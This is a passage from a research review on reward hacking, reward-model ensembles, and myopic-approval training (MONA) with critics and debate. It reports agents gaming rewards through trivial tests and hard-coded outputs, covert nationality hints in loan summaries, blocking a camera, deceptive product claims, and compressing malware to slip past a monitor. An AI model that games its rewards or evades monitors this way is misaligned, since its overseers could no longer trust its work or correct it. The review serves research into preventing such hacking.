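Unlike debate, which gives one judge more to read, an ensemble has several judges score the same thing. In most ensemble experiments, researchers train several small reward models on ratings of a language model's answers and combine their scores. They then optimize against the combined score, using either RL or best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers. They treat the scores of a larger reward model, called the gold model, as the true scores and don't use it in the optimization.

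*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed that optimizing against a small reward model at first raised the score given by a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, and later lowered it. This later fall is called overoptimization, and an ensemble helps if it delays or prevents it.

In all but one of the studies described here, approvers scored whole answers to single questions rather than steps in a longer task. As in the debate experiments, these approvers therefore did not have to predict how an action would affect later work.

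The gold model also makes the test easier for ensembles than real oversight would be. It usually supplies the ratings used to train the small models, as in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues. The small models then can't inherit a human bias, such as a preference for short code changes, because the gold model's ratings define what counts as good. Their errors come from limited data, limited size and chance, and such errors are more likely to differ between ensemble members.

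### The first results

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, and compared the results. Their ensembles had between three and ten members, according to Hahami and colleagues. In some runs, Coste and colleagues added 25% noise to the training labels to imitate unreliable raters. Their searches covered up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With a single approver and 12,500 candidates, the winner's score could be too high by up to 4.3 standard deviations under Afrin and Shihab's bound.

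Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n selection, two pessimistic rules, taking the ensemble's minimum score and penalizing variance among its scores, showed no overoptimization, while taking the mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The pessimistic rules improved the final result by up to 70%.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in RL than in best-of-n, probably because best-of-n can only select among answers that the original model would write, whereas RL can move the model towards answers it would almost never have written. The two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization in RL, but Coste and colleagues eliminated it only by also adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model, which did not reduce performance.

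Larger ensembles didn't necessarily help. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three members because earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth. Correlated errors would explain this. If the correlation between approvers' errors is 0.5, the variance of their mean error is 67% of a single approver's with three approvers and 60% with five.

The same paper tested an ensemble that needs less compute, a single network with three output layers that each give a score. The reward models and the trained model had 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 6.7-billion-parameter version of the same model. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell over 15 passes through the data. The three-output version counteracted this fall, on average over three runs. Extra outputs add almost no compute, so a developer could use dozens of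 them. But they all depend on the same network, and if that network doesn't detect that a payment has disappeared, none of the scores can reflect it. A gold model from the same family might also fail to detect it, and the experiment would then count the trick as a success.

### Where the members have to differ

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches it to predict ratings. Both stages involve random choices, which a number called the seed determines. One way to build an ensemble is to copy one pretrained model and fine-tune each copy with a different seed. Repeating the pretraining with different seeds as well takes much more compute.

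*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, using both RL and selection among finished answers. Both kinds of ensemble beat individual reward models, and the ones with different pretraining seeds generalized better.

They explain that ratings cover only some kinds of answer, so two reward models can fit the same ratings equally well and still score an unusual answer very differently. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model, its answers didn't score better on another reward model trained on the same data. An ensemble can catch an answer that only some of its members overrate. Reward models built from the same pretrained model probably give similar scores to the kinds of answer the ratings don't cover, so they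 would share more errors.

Even the ensembles with separate pretraining didn't eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds that survived because every member made similar mistakes. A preference for longer answers can come from the ratings themselves, so new pretraining would not remove it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also lists answers that imitate a good style without much content, and answers that are too cautious.

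Pessimistic scoring, which takes the lowest score in the ensemble, can make a shared error worse. Hahami and colleagues note that Eisenstein and colleagues reported the minimum sometimes did worse than the mean when an ensemble was small or its members were alike. Suppose three approvers give the discarded payment error 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, and give an honest repair 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 because one of them finds it hard to follow. The discarded payment error then beats the repair by 0.13 on the mean and by 0.19 on the minimum.

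### Fooling some members but not others

How much a penalty for disagreement helps depends on how often training finds steps that fool only part of the ensemble. *Pessimism's Paradox* claims that training finds such steps quickly, but bases this on an experiment on cautious training in which the approvers were not pessimistic at all.

The researchers first trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model offline, on a fixed set of stored preferences, with a weak, medium or strong constraint to stay close to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further on its own fresh solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward was the plain mean of the scores from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models, each fine-tuned on a different random resample of the same data. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure true performance.

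To measure hacking, the researchers divided the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run.

| Strength of the pull in offline training | Measured hacking | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

On this measure, the most conservative model hacked most, and the reward models disagreed most about its solutions. We would expect this if it had learned to fool some reward models but not others. However, the paper doesn't report each reward model's scores separately, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

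The measure is also doubtful. For the least conservative model, the difference fell as low as minus three million. The formula would give such a figure if the model had solved none of the problems in the first measurement and about a third in a later one, because it would then divide the accuracy by a constant of about one ten-millionth. A chance score of zero in the first measurement would make almost every later difference negative, so the model would appear to hack very little. The paper reports no repeated runs.

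The results did not support the proposed mechanism either. The researchers expected conservative training to make the model's output less varied and to push its solutions away from the reward models' training data. Variety was nearly the same in all three versions, and the most conservative model's solutions were the closest to that data. The experiment is a reason to test the assumption that a cautious starting point makes later training safe, but it is weak evidence about ensembles. A better test would record every ensemble member's score throughout training and check which scores rise as true quality falls.

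### What five real judges were worth

Afrin and Shihab tested their theory on existing reward models. In one audit, small language models wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and a panel of judges selected the answer with the highest average score. The largest panel had four judges: two versions of DeBERTa, one Gemma model and one Mistral model. A reward model from the Llama family served as the gold model.

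The panel of four judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges, though this estimate may be too low because noise in the gold model counts as shared error. Compared with one DeBERTa judge, the panel overstated the quality of the chosen answer by 33% less with one answer-writing model and 46% less with the other. But the quality lost by not choosing the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%.

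Replacing the gold model could also change the results. Afrin and Shihab compared two candidate gold models from different families. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that scored higher with one model tended to score lower with the other. This casts doubt on any experiment outside mathematics or code that relies on a single gold model.

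A second audit avoided the problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. A very small model, right only 3% of the time, wrote 32 solutions to each question. Of the 120 test questions, 44 had at least one correct solution.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Correct choices out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, picked on other questions | 9 |
| Mean of five judges | 12 |
| Minimum of five judges | 13 |
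| Mean minus an uncertainty penalty | 13 |

Using five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with the average single judge. The pessimistic rules chose correctly on one more question than the mean did, but the uncertainty ranges from two fewer to five more. With so few correct solutions to find, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result doesn't contradict the finding by Coste and colleagues that pessimism helps, since they searched through hundreds of times as many answers and added noise to the labels.

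### Judges from different developers

Few developers will pretrain a model five times to build an ensemble, but they can now use approvers from several companies. These approvers should differ in pretraining, and often in the ratings. Verga and colleagues (2024) found that a jury of smaller models from different families could outperform a single large judge on several benchmarks.

Combining models from different companies helps less than the number of companies suggests. Afrin and Shihab summarize several measurements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that their errors are substantially correlated, and that a different developer or architecture doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) linked similarity between models to judges' preferences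 and to oversight failures. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine leading models from seven families amounted to about two independent votes.

If nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, their errors have an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

An average correlation is also a poor guide to how often *all* the approvers are wrong together, as Chen (2026) proved. Suppose there are four steps and three approvers, each of which misjudges two steps. In the first panel, the approvers misjudge steps 1 and 2, steps 1 and 3, and steps 1 and 4, respectively. In the second, they misjudge steps 1 and 2, steps 1 and 3, and steps 2 and 3. Any two approvers share exactly one mistake in either panel, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But no step in the second panel is misjudged by all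 three approvers, whereas all three in the first misjudge step 1, so an agent trained against the first panel needs to find only that step.

Kim, Goel, Kohli and their colleagues measured errors on material that had not been optimized against the panel. Training would favour steps on which the approvers' errors coincide, so nine approvers could be worth fewer than two independent votes after training. Afrin and Shihab recommend measuring the correlation on outputs that the optimized model can produce. For step-level approval, this means repeating the measurement as the agent changes. The agent's model family also matters, because Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed that models tend to favour answers from related models.

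### Penalizing the unfamiliar

Yu and colleagues tested their penalty for unusual answers with a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write up to 512 solutions per problem. They then selected one solution by the reward model's score, by the penalty alone (which picks the most typical-looking solution), or by both. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, first with the number of solutions that worked best and then with 512.

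| Problems | Reward model | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The researchers trained the penalty only on school mathematics, but it also helped on the other two sets, where the best method was still to ignore the reward model. Extensive search against the reward model on BIG-Bench Hard selected almost no correct answers. Adding the penalty recovered only part of the loss, because a penalty can't make a score useful when wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

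Part of the penalty's gain may come from filtering out badly formatted solutions. One problem is to find the difference between Raymond's and David's laundry, given that Sarah does 400 pounds, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. A long solution took half of David's 100 pounds instead of half of Sarah's 400, and so got 50 instead of 100. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. But Yu and colleagues think it dropped because it didn't present the final answer in the required format. An agent in training could learn the format without fixing its reasoning.

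Miao and colleagues use a similar penalty during RL, also with a single reward model. They penalize answers whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from those of the pre-RL model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they report that hacked answers were clear outliers and normal ones were not. They also propose a warning signal, the share of answers so far away that fewer than 1% of the pre-RL model's answers should be as extreme. A developer could stop training when this share rises.

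GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, so a trick that also fooled GPT-4 would not appear among them.

### Discounting single actions

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) is the exception because it scores individual actions. In the simplest test, an agent moves around a grid of 36 squares. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and 4 for entering a trap. The agent can collect the trap's reward repeatedly, although entering the trap is bad for the true objective.

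The agent keeps five estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and three simulated annotators also rate the actions. The agent then ranks actions by

average estimate / (1 + λ(α × disagreement between estimates + β × disagreement between annotators))

where λ sets the strength of the discount, and α and β weight its two sources. For the two repairs of the payment import that both averaged 0.67, with only the approvers' disagreement counting and a weight of 1, this rule gives the misleading change 0.53 and the honest one 0.64. It needs scores that can't be negative. Dividing −1 by 2 gives −0.5, so disagreement would make a bad action look better.

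An ordinary agent entered the trap about 16 times per episode by the end of training. The next table shows what each part of the method contributed.

| Version | Trap visits per episode |
|---|---|
| Measures both kinds of disagreement but doesn't act on them | 13.5 |
| Discounts for disagreement between annotators | 9 |
| Discounts for disagreement between its own estimates | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

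The full method improved the true return from −19.8 to −4.0, avoiding most of the harm. On a larger grid with three traps, the paper gives two sets of counts that differ by a factor of about 30, but both show a reduction of about 93%.

Singha wrote the annotators' behaviour into the simulation. One rates the trap accurately, one finds it mildly attractive, and the third gives it wildly varying scores, so their disagreement flags the trap. The method explicitly assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, and the simulation makes this true by design.

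The experiment also doesn't test MONA. The annotators rate one action at a time, but the agent's estimates include later rewards, so it still trains over whole episodes. The discount would work on approval scores only if real approvers disagreed about misleading steps as reliably as Singha's annotators disagree about the trap.

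## Experiments on step-level approval itself

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks designed so that ordinary RL would learn a multi-step hack. In the two tasks that used a language model, ordinary RL and MONA received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first. The approval for early steps was crude in both of these tasks.

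| Task | Approval for early steps | What it overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | A language model's rating of whether each test is valid and correct | Whether the tests cover the problem |
| Summarize a loan application, then decide | A penalty if a language model finds references to nationality | Nearly everything else that makes a summary useful |
| Push a box into a hole watched by a camera | The reward that a well-behaved policy would go on to collect | Nothing, until the researchers added random errors |

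### Writing the tests and then the program

The agent in the coding task was Gemini 1.5 Flash. It was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. For each problem, the agent first wrote ten tests. A fixed copy of the same model gave each test 1 point if its input was allowed and its expected output was right, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 if neither did. The agent then wrote a program and received a score equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers measured the true quality of the programs with separate tests not used in training.

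After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had produced strong reward hacking. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, the ordinary RL agent wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more reward, but its programs did worse on the separate tests.

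Filan asked Lindner why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was the rater, which was told to check correctness but probably also preferred more thorough tests. He considered this realistic, because a person with limited understanding would still find ten identical tests odd. The researchers never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone.

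That version would have been a useful test of approval gaming, because rewarding correctness alone favours easy tests. Suppose the agent gets the expected output right in 90% of varied tests and in all trivial ones. The varied tests then earn an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, and the trivial ones earn 1. Such errors are plausible, since both agents wrote some wrong expected outputs partway through training. MONA removes the later benefit of trivial tests, but the agent still has an incentive to write them if the approver already prefers them. The good result in this task therefore depended partly on a preference the rater hadn't been told to have.

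### Hard-coded outputs and the length penalty

The agent could also cheat in the second step alone by hard-coding the expected outputs. Lindner said this sometimes happened, and more often under ordinary RL than under MONA, though he didn't know why. The researchers limited this with a penalty of 0.002 per character of code.

The penalty works only when an honest program is short. With ten tests, each passed test is worth 0.1, which equals the penalty for 50 characters. A line that handles one test input might take about 25 characters, so a program with ten such lines would have about 275 characters in all.

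| Program | Tests passed | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded outputs | 10 of 10 | 275 characters | 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 |
| Honest solution to an easy problem | 10 of 10 | 150 characters | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Honest solution to a harder problem | 10 of 10 | 400 characters | 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 |

The lengths are invented, but they produce penalties within the experiment's typical range of 0.2 to 1. An agent that can't solve a problem also gains from hard-coding, because each 25-character line earns a reward of 0.1 and incurs a penalty of only 0.05.

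The penalty counters only one known trick. Unlike a critic or an expert, it doesn't help the overseer understand the program better. In the payment import, it would favour the four lines that discard the error over the three-file repair. Returning a list unchanged takes eight fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016. Farquhar and colleagues think this made the trivial-test hack particularly strong under ordinary RL.

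### Loan decisions with the nationality hidden

In the loan task, the agent summarizes an application and then accepts or rejects it based only on the summary. In the artificial data, the correct label is always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones, while a rule based on whether income exceeds expenses matches the label only 70% of the time. The agent earns 1 for a decision that matches the label and −1 for any other, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the result the researchers wanted.

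MONA reached roughly that level and ordinary RL exceeded it. Neither agent mentioned nationality enough to receive more than a negligible penalty. To test whether nationality affected the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the label the same. The ordinary RL agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed. One applicant was a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. The ordinary RL agent's summary described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English, it warned that she had very little disposable income.

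In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary RL agent still didn't mention it and still conveyed it indirectly, which shows how little the approval mattered here. The researchers think the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before RL, so training rarely had a chance to reinforce mentioning it.

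An easy reward for a single step was therefore available, but training did not find it. This weakens any conclusion drawn from the absence of approval gaming in these tasks. A model may fail to exploit a weakness in the approval only because it never tries the relevant action, and a different model or a longer run might find it.

The approval did not reward the MONA agent for including useful facts in its summaries. Lindner suggested that the agent included them anyway because the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so it could repeat most of the information. For longer documents, he would add a rater who checks whether the summary contains everything relevant.

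Filan also pointed out that a summary might accidentally contain traces of nationality, and that MONA would still reward the second step for using them. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training. The approval for the first step would then have to penalize traces that the monitor doesn't notice.

### How accurate the approval had to be

The third task, Camera Dropbox, let the researchers vary the quality of the approval. An agent moves around a grid of 16 squares and can push two boxes. The designers want it to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees this. But the reward is 1 for every box in the hole, minus 0.01 for each move. The agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole.

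The researchers first calculated a policy that pushes in only one box, then based the approval for each move on the expected reward from following this policy afterwards. With exact approval, MONA taught the agent to push in one box. When training took more of the later rewards into account, the agent began to block the camera.

In another test, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent still learned to stop blocking it with MONA. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because an agent that starts with the hack doesn't need to discover it.

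The researchers then added random errors to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9. A detour loses only a few hundredths of a point, so errors of this size hide most of the difference between a good move and a poor one. The agent could still learn the task if training also counted the rewards of the next several moves. Lindner recalled that counting roughly five to fifteen moves produced good behaviour, while counting more brought back the hack.

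Farquhar and colleagues conclude that even inaccurate approval can work well. But in this task they compensated for inaccurate approval by making training less myopic, which brings back some of the incentive that MONA removes. This was safe only because the hack took more moves than the training horizon covered. They acknowledge that developers of real systems won't know how many steps a hack takes and will have to estimate conservatively.

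Random errors are also easier to handle than the systematic ones behind approval gaming. Lindner called random noise "pretty benign" and expected systematic bias to cause more trouble. The agent can also move to at most four neighbouring squares at each step, and with four equally good options, the optimizer's curse averages only about one standard deviation of the noise. A language model can choose among an enormous number of possible summaries or programs, so it has far more chances to find one the approver overrates.

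The choice of tasks also favours MONA, because the researchers needed ones in which agents trained with ordinary RL would learn to hack. They tried another task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could profit by secretly taking turns to win at low prices. Under ordinary RL, the agents tried this but settled on the same honest bidding as under MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. Lindner said that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations and had not achieved them.

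### When simulated outcomes hurt and when they help

When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on a frozen model's decisions, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

For example, suppose an English applicant's income exceeds her expenses, but her label is "reject". A neutral summary leads the frozen model to accept her, which earns −1, while a gloomy summary leads it to reject her, which earns 1. Approval based on the outcome therefore rewards the agent for being gloomy about this applicant.

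The researchers describe this as a return of multi-step hacking, but it is also approval gaming as defined here. The frozen model learns nothing, so the trained agent does all the manipulating in one step, and an overseer who understood the summary would reject it. The researchers saw a similar pattern under ordinary RL. Early in training, the agent's summaries influenced a frozen model almost as effectively as they influenced the agent itself, which the researchers call a single-step hack. Later, the agent became better than the frozen model at reading its own hints, so success depended on coordination between the two steps, which they call a multi-step hack.

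Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, got the opposite result using simulated outcomes. They trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see the full product details. In ordinary RLHF, a simulated customer rated the advice before learning whether the purchase was good. Ratings rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

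In the alternative setup, the simulated customer made a decision and learned how it turned out before rating the advice. Ratings and real value then rose together, and the chatbot truthfully told the customer that no television on offer had 8K resolution. In a later study with humans, Liang and colleagues found that participants made better purchases and felt less regret with chatbots trained this way than with those trained with ordinary RLHF.

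The results differ partly because the two outcomes measure different things. The shop's outcome shows whether the customer got what they needed, which is close to what the designers care about. The loan outcome shows whether the decision matched a biased label, so an agent can score better on it by discriminating. Showing a rater the outcome corrects the rater's mistaken forecast, but doesn't help if the outcome is the wrong target.

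The agents' words also affect the simulations differently. Liang and colleagues compare two estimates of how well a customer will fare. The first uses the customer's beliefs about the products after the conversation, which the chatbot can distort. The second uses a simulator's beliefs about the products, which the simulator can form without seeing the conversation. The chatbot can still persuade a customer to buy the wrong television, but it can't give the simulated television 8K resolution. In the loan task, the summary is the frozen model's only information about the applicant, so changing its tone can change the outcome directly.

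For a coding agent, this suggests running the proposed change in a simulator that isn't given the agent's description of it. The simulator must still run the change itself, so the agent can learn to exploit whatever the simulator fails to check. For example, counting error messages would miss the discarded payments, but comparing the shop's accounts with the bank's totals would expose them.

Farquhar and colleagues agree that *RLHS* addresses a single-step hack, but they worry that feedback based on outcomes encourages multi-step hacks. For future superhuman systems, they consider it safer to keep approval as a forecast and use scalable oversight against single-step hacks. The shopping experiments can't settle this disagreement because the chatbot's part ends before the customer acts, so the chatbot has no later steps to prepare for.

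### A learned approver in the camera task

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already behaved as intended, and no real overseer has such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), by the independent researcher Nathan Heath, replaced the exact approval with a learned approver. One simple model predicted the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and another predicted the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

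| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the training. The third row comes from Heath's own experiments, and the agent in that run apparently failed the task in about 88% of cases.

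The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence that the approver prevented it, because the agent trained for only 1,536 moves (about 31 full-length episodes of 50 moves), compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent rarely pushed in even one box, and hacking is harder because it requires blocking the camera and pushing in both. Heath acknowledges that the approver may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. A fairer comparison would be to run ordinary RL for the same 1,536 moves. If that agent didn't hack either, there would be no reason to credit the approver.

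The learned approver also relied on someone already being able to recognize the hack, because its training required examples labelled as intended or hacked. MONA is meant to work without that ability, and an overseer who has it can penalize the hack directly. A harder test would train the approver on ratings from people who don't know about the camera trick.

Heath's paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It covers a single toy environment, most of its results come from one run each, and AI agents carried out some of the experiments. Its main value is the reusable code for swapping one approver for another.

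### MONA with the four aids remains untested

No known published experiment has trained an agent on a multi-step task with myopic approval from an overseer assisted by a critic, a debate, an approver ensemble or expert audits. Farquhar and colleagues recommend such a combination but didn't test one, and Heath lists it as future work. The debate experiment by Brown-Cohen and Kenton had only one step per episode.

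The coding task would be a convenient place to start because it already contains both kinds of hack and has separate tests for measuring true performance. Researchers could remove the length penalty and let a critic read the tests and the program before the overseer scores each step. A useful critic would point out that ten tests are identical or that a program only recognizes particular inputs. The approval would need to outweigh the reward for passing the tests, since a hard-coded program passes all of them.

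Training four agents, using ordinary RL and MONA each with and without the critic, would separate the effect of the critic from that of MONA. If the critic prevented both hacks under ordinary RL as well, MONA would have added nothing in this task. The experiment would also need to run long enough for the agent to learn how to get hard-coded programs past the critic.

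## Whether assistance removes approval gaming or moves it

A critic that exposes hard-coded programs might lead the agent to write programs that solve the task. But approval gaming might move instead of stopping, either because the agent switches to a cheat the critic misses or because the critic learns to mislead the overseer.

### The errors that remain

An overseer helped by a critic, a panel or an expert still gives one score per step, and that score still contains errors. Training favours the action with the highest score, so the help changes what the agent learns only if it changes which action scores highest. Once the help has exposed the top-scoring action as a trick, training favours the action with the next-highest score, which the overseer may also be overrating.

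Suppose 100 different tricks would each outscore honest work, and an aid exposes each one with 95% probability, independently of the others. The aid would look excellent in a test on fixed outputs. But the agent needs only one trick that the aid misses, and on average the aid misses five. The chance that it exposes all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

These numbers make the objection look stronger than it is, because tricks are rarely independent. An aid that compares the shop's accounts with the bank's file exposes every change that loses payments, however the agent writes it. A surviving trick may also be harder to find than honest work, or do less harm than the old one. If the agent moves from a repair worth 0.3 to an overrated one worth 0.6, the gaming continues but the shop is better off. The objection shows that gaming can continue under any imperfect aid, but not how much.

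The aids share some of the remaining errors with the overseer, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal those errors. Others come from the aids themselves. An aid can also bring back multi-step hacking by improving the overseer's forecast of a result without improving their understanding of how it comes about.

An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how an aid can create an error of its own. They imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending out ransomware, which a monitor catches by scanning outgoing code. Under ordinary RL, an agent trained against the monitor might learn to compress the malicious code so that the monitor misses it. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make the step look more useful to the overseer. But that holds only if the monitor doesn't influence approval. If the overseer reads the monitor's report before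 scoring the step, compressed code gets a clean report and a higher score, so the agent has a reason to compress it. In general, training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it while keeping the behaviour the monitor was meant to catch.

### A critic that trains alongside the agent

The objection depends on the assisted approver staying the same while the agent learns. This is true of a frozen reward model, but not of a critic in training. When the agent finds a new trick, the critic gets more reward for exposing it, so the trick may soon stop raising the agent's reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate is therefore more likely than updating reward models to keep working as AI systems improve, because the model being judged also helps the judge. Frozen critics failed in their preliminary runs, which fits this view.

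An agent trained against a frozen critic can win approval by finding a step that this particular critic handles badly. If the critic keeps learning and learns well enough, training instead pushes the agent towards the step that would keep the highest approval after the critique most damaging to it.

In the payment import, a sound objection lowered approval of the change that discarded the error from 0.7 to 0.2. An unsound objection about thousands separators lowered approval of the honest repair from 0.6 to 0.1. If no critique can lower either score further, the bad change ends up with the higher approval, and a more skilful critic only makes that outcome more reliable. If the overseer instead checks the bank's documentation and dismisses the unsound objection, the honest repair stays at 0.6 and is preferred. Training the critic therefore works when the most damaging critique of a good step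 lowers approval less than the most damaging critique of a bad step.

Whether assistance removes approval gaming or moves it depends largely on the judge, who doesn't improve. Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for fixed outputs, that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge checks the critic's claims. During training, both would have to hold for the agent's newest steps, including ones it had learned to write because they confuse critics.

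The critic can also learn to game the judge, because its reward depends on what the judge believes. Training optimizes it against the judge just as it optimizes the agent, and critics have already learned to win by writing at length and raising spurious objections. Telling the critic to be fair didn't help. Kenton and colleagues instructed it in some runs to act as an "Honest Broker", confirming correct solutions and criticizing only flaws that mattered, and in others to make the strongest case against the solution. After training, both versions attacked and quibbled in the same way. Allowing debates to end in a draw didn't beat the baseline in preliminary runs either.

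The critic would have to lose reward, on average, for making false objections. One possibility is to have an expert check some objections. Suppose a false objection gains the critic 0.5 points by lowering a good step's approval from 0.6 to 0.1, and the critic loses 5 points when an expert finds the objection false. False objections then lower the critic's expected reward once the expert checks more than 10% of objections. Checking 10% of 100,000 objections at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. The figures are invented, but checking one stated objection should take much less time than reviewing a whole change. A critic could still gain reward from false objections that experts also believe.

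### Forecasts that miss the route

Ngo's 2020 case against myopic training is that an overseer who approves actions by imagining their results does mentally what ordinary RL does with real results. If the overseer misjudges a result, the mistake affects their approval of the current action. Suppose an overseer approves whatever they expect to bring in more berries. The agent then gains approval by acquiring land, money and influence, once the overseer sees that these lead to berries. Most people care how the berries were obtained and would object to the agent driving farmers off their land, but only if they saw it happening.

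Lindner first answered Filan by agreeing that the policy in the argument exists and would score well if training found it. But he thought training was much less likely to reach it, because training makes small changes and each has to improve the score locally. It seemed to him that a model would already have to be planning over the long term to form a plan to exploit the overseer's forecast.

Filan wasn't convinced and gave an example he called very unrealistic. An AI makes chemicals for an overseer to assess, and by accident it makes one that is pleasant but slightly toxic to the brain. The overseer imagines taking it, feeling good and giving a thumbs-up, and so gives a thumbs-up now. A slightly more toxic version would score slightly higher, so each change is rewarded immediately and the agent never has to plan. Lindner had no reason to rule this out and said the question was how likely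 it was. He added that a forecast offers some protection, because someone who sees a simulation of themselves taking the chemical and then approving of it will be more suspicious than someone who gives a score after taking it.

Their disagreement about the middle zone, in which an overseer foresees success but misses how it comes about, can be put as a product:

chance of approving a hack for its payoff = F × M

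F is the chance that the overseer foresees the payoff, and M is the chance that an overseer who foresees it misses what is wrong with the route. The table uses invented figures.

| Overseer | F | M | F × M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| With an accurate forecast and no explanation | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| With an accurate forecast and an account of the route | 90% | 3% | 2.7% |

Filan argues that the dangerous overseer has both a high F and a high M. Lindner answers that M usually falls as F rises. That is plausible when one person thinks a plan through, but less so when the forecast comes from someone else.

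A prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast, separates the two almost completely. Farquhar and colleagues apply this to their loan task. Traders might notice that a summary hints at the applicant's nationality, realize that the hint will lead to a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer sees the high price and approves the summary, rewarding the hack without understanding it. This can happen without anyone lying, because traders are paid for accurate forecasts and not for explanations. If their pay depends on what happens in the world, observed outcomes also influence the approval, much as they would through a critic rewarded for predicting real failures.

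Lindner's exception for prediction markets applies to other aids to different degrees. A panel of approvers trained to forecast usefulness gives the overseer a number, as a market does. An expert writing a report can describe how the result is achieved. In a debate, the defender gains by emphasizing the good result, so the overseer relies on the critic to bring up how it is achieved. The danger is greatest when the forecaster is better than the critic.

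Explanations don't help an overseer when nobody can yet predict how a step will achieve its goal. In another of Filan's examples, the agent sets up something that will pursue a goal by itself, such as a program or a company. The overseer correctly expects it to reach the goal but can't predict how. An overseer could refuse to approve such steps, but Filan noted that they are hard to identify, since even asking a friend for help sets another optimizer to work. Lindner regarded the example as a case of judging a step only by the outcome it is meant to produce. The cautious choice is to give a low score to any step if nobody can foresee how it will work, but that would also rule out a lot of ordinary delegation.

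### An early warning from human evaluators

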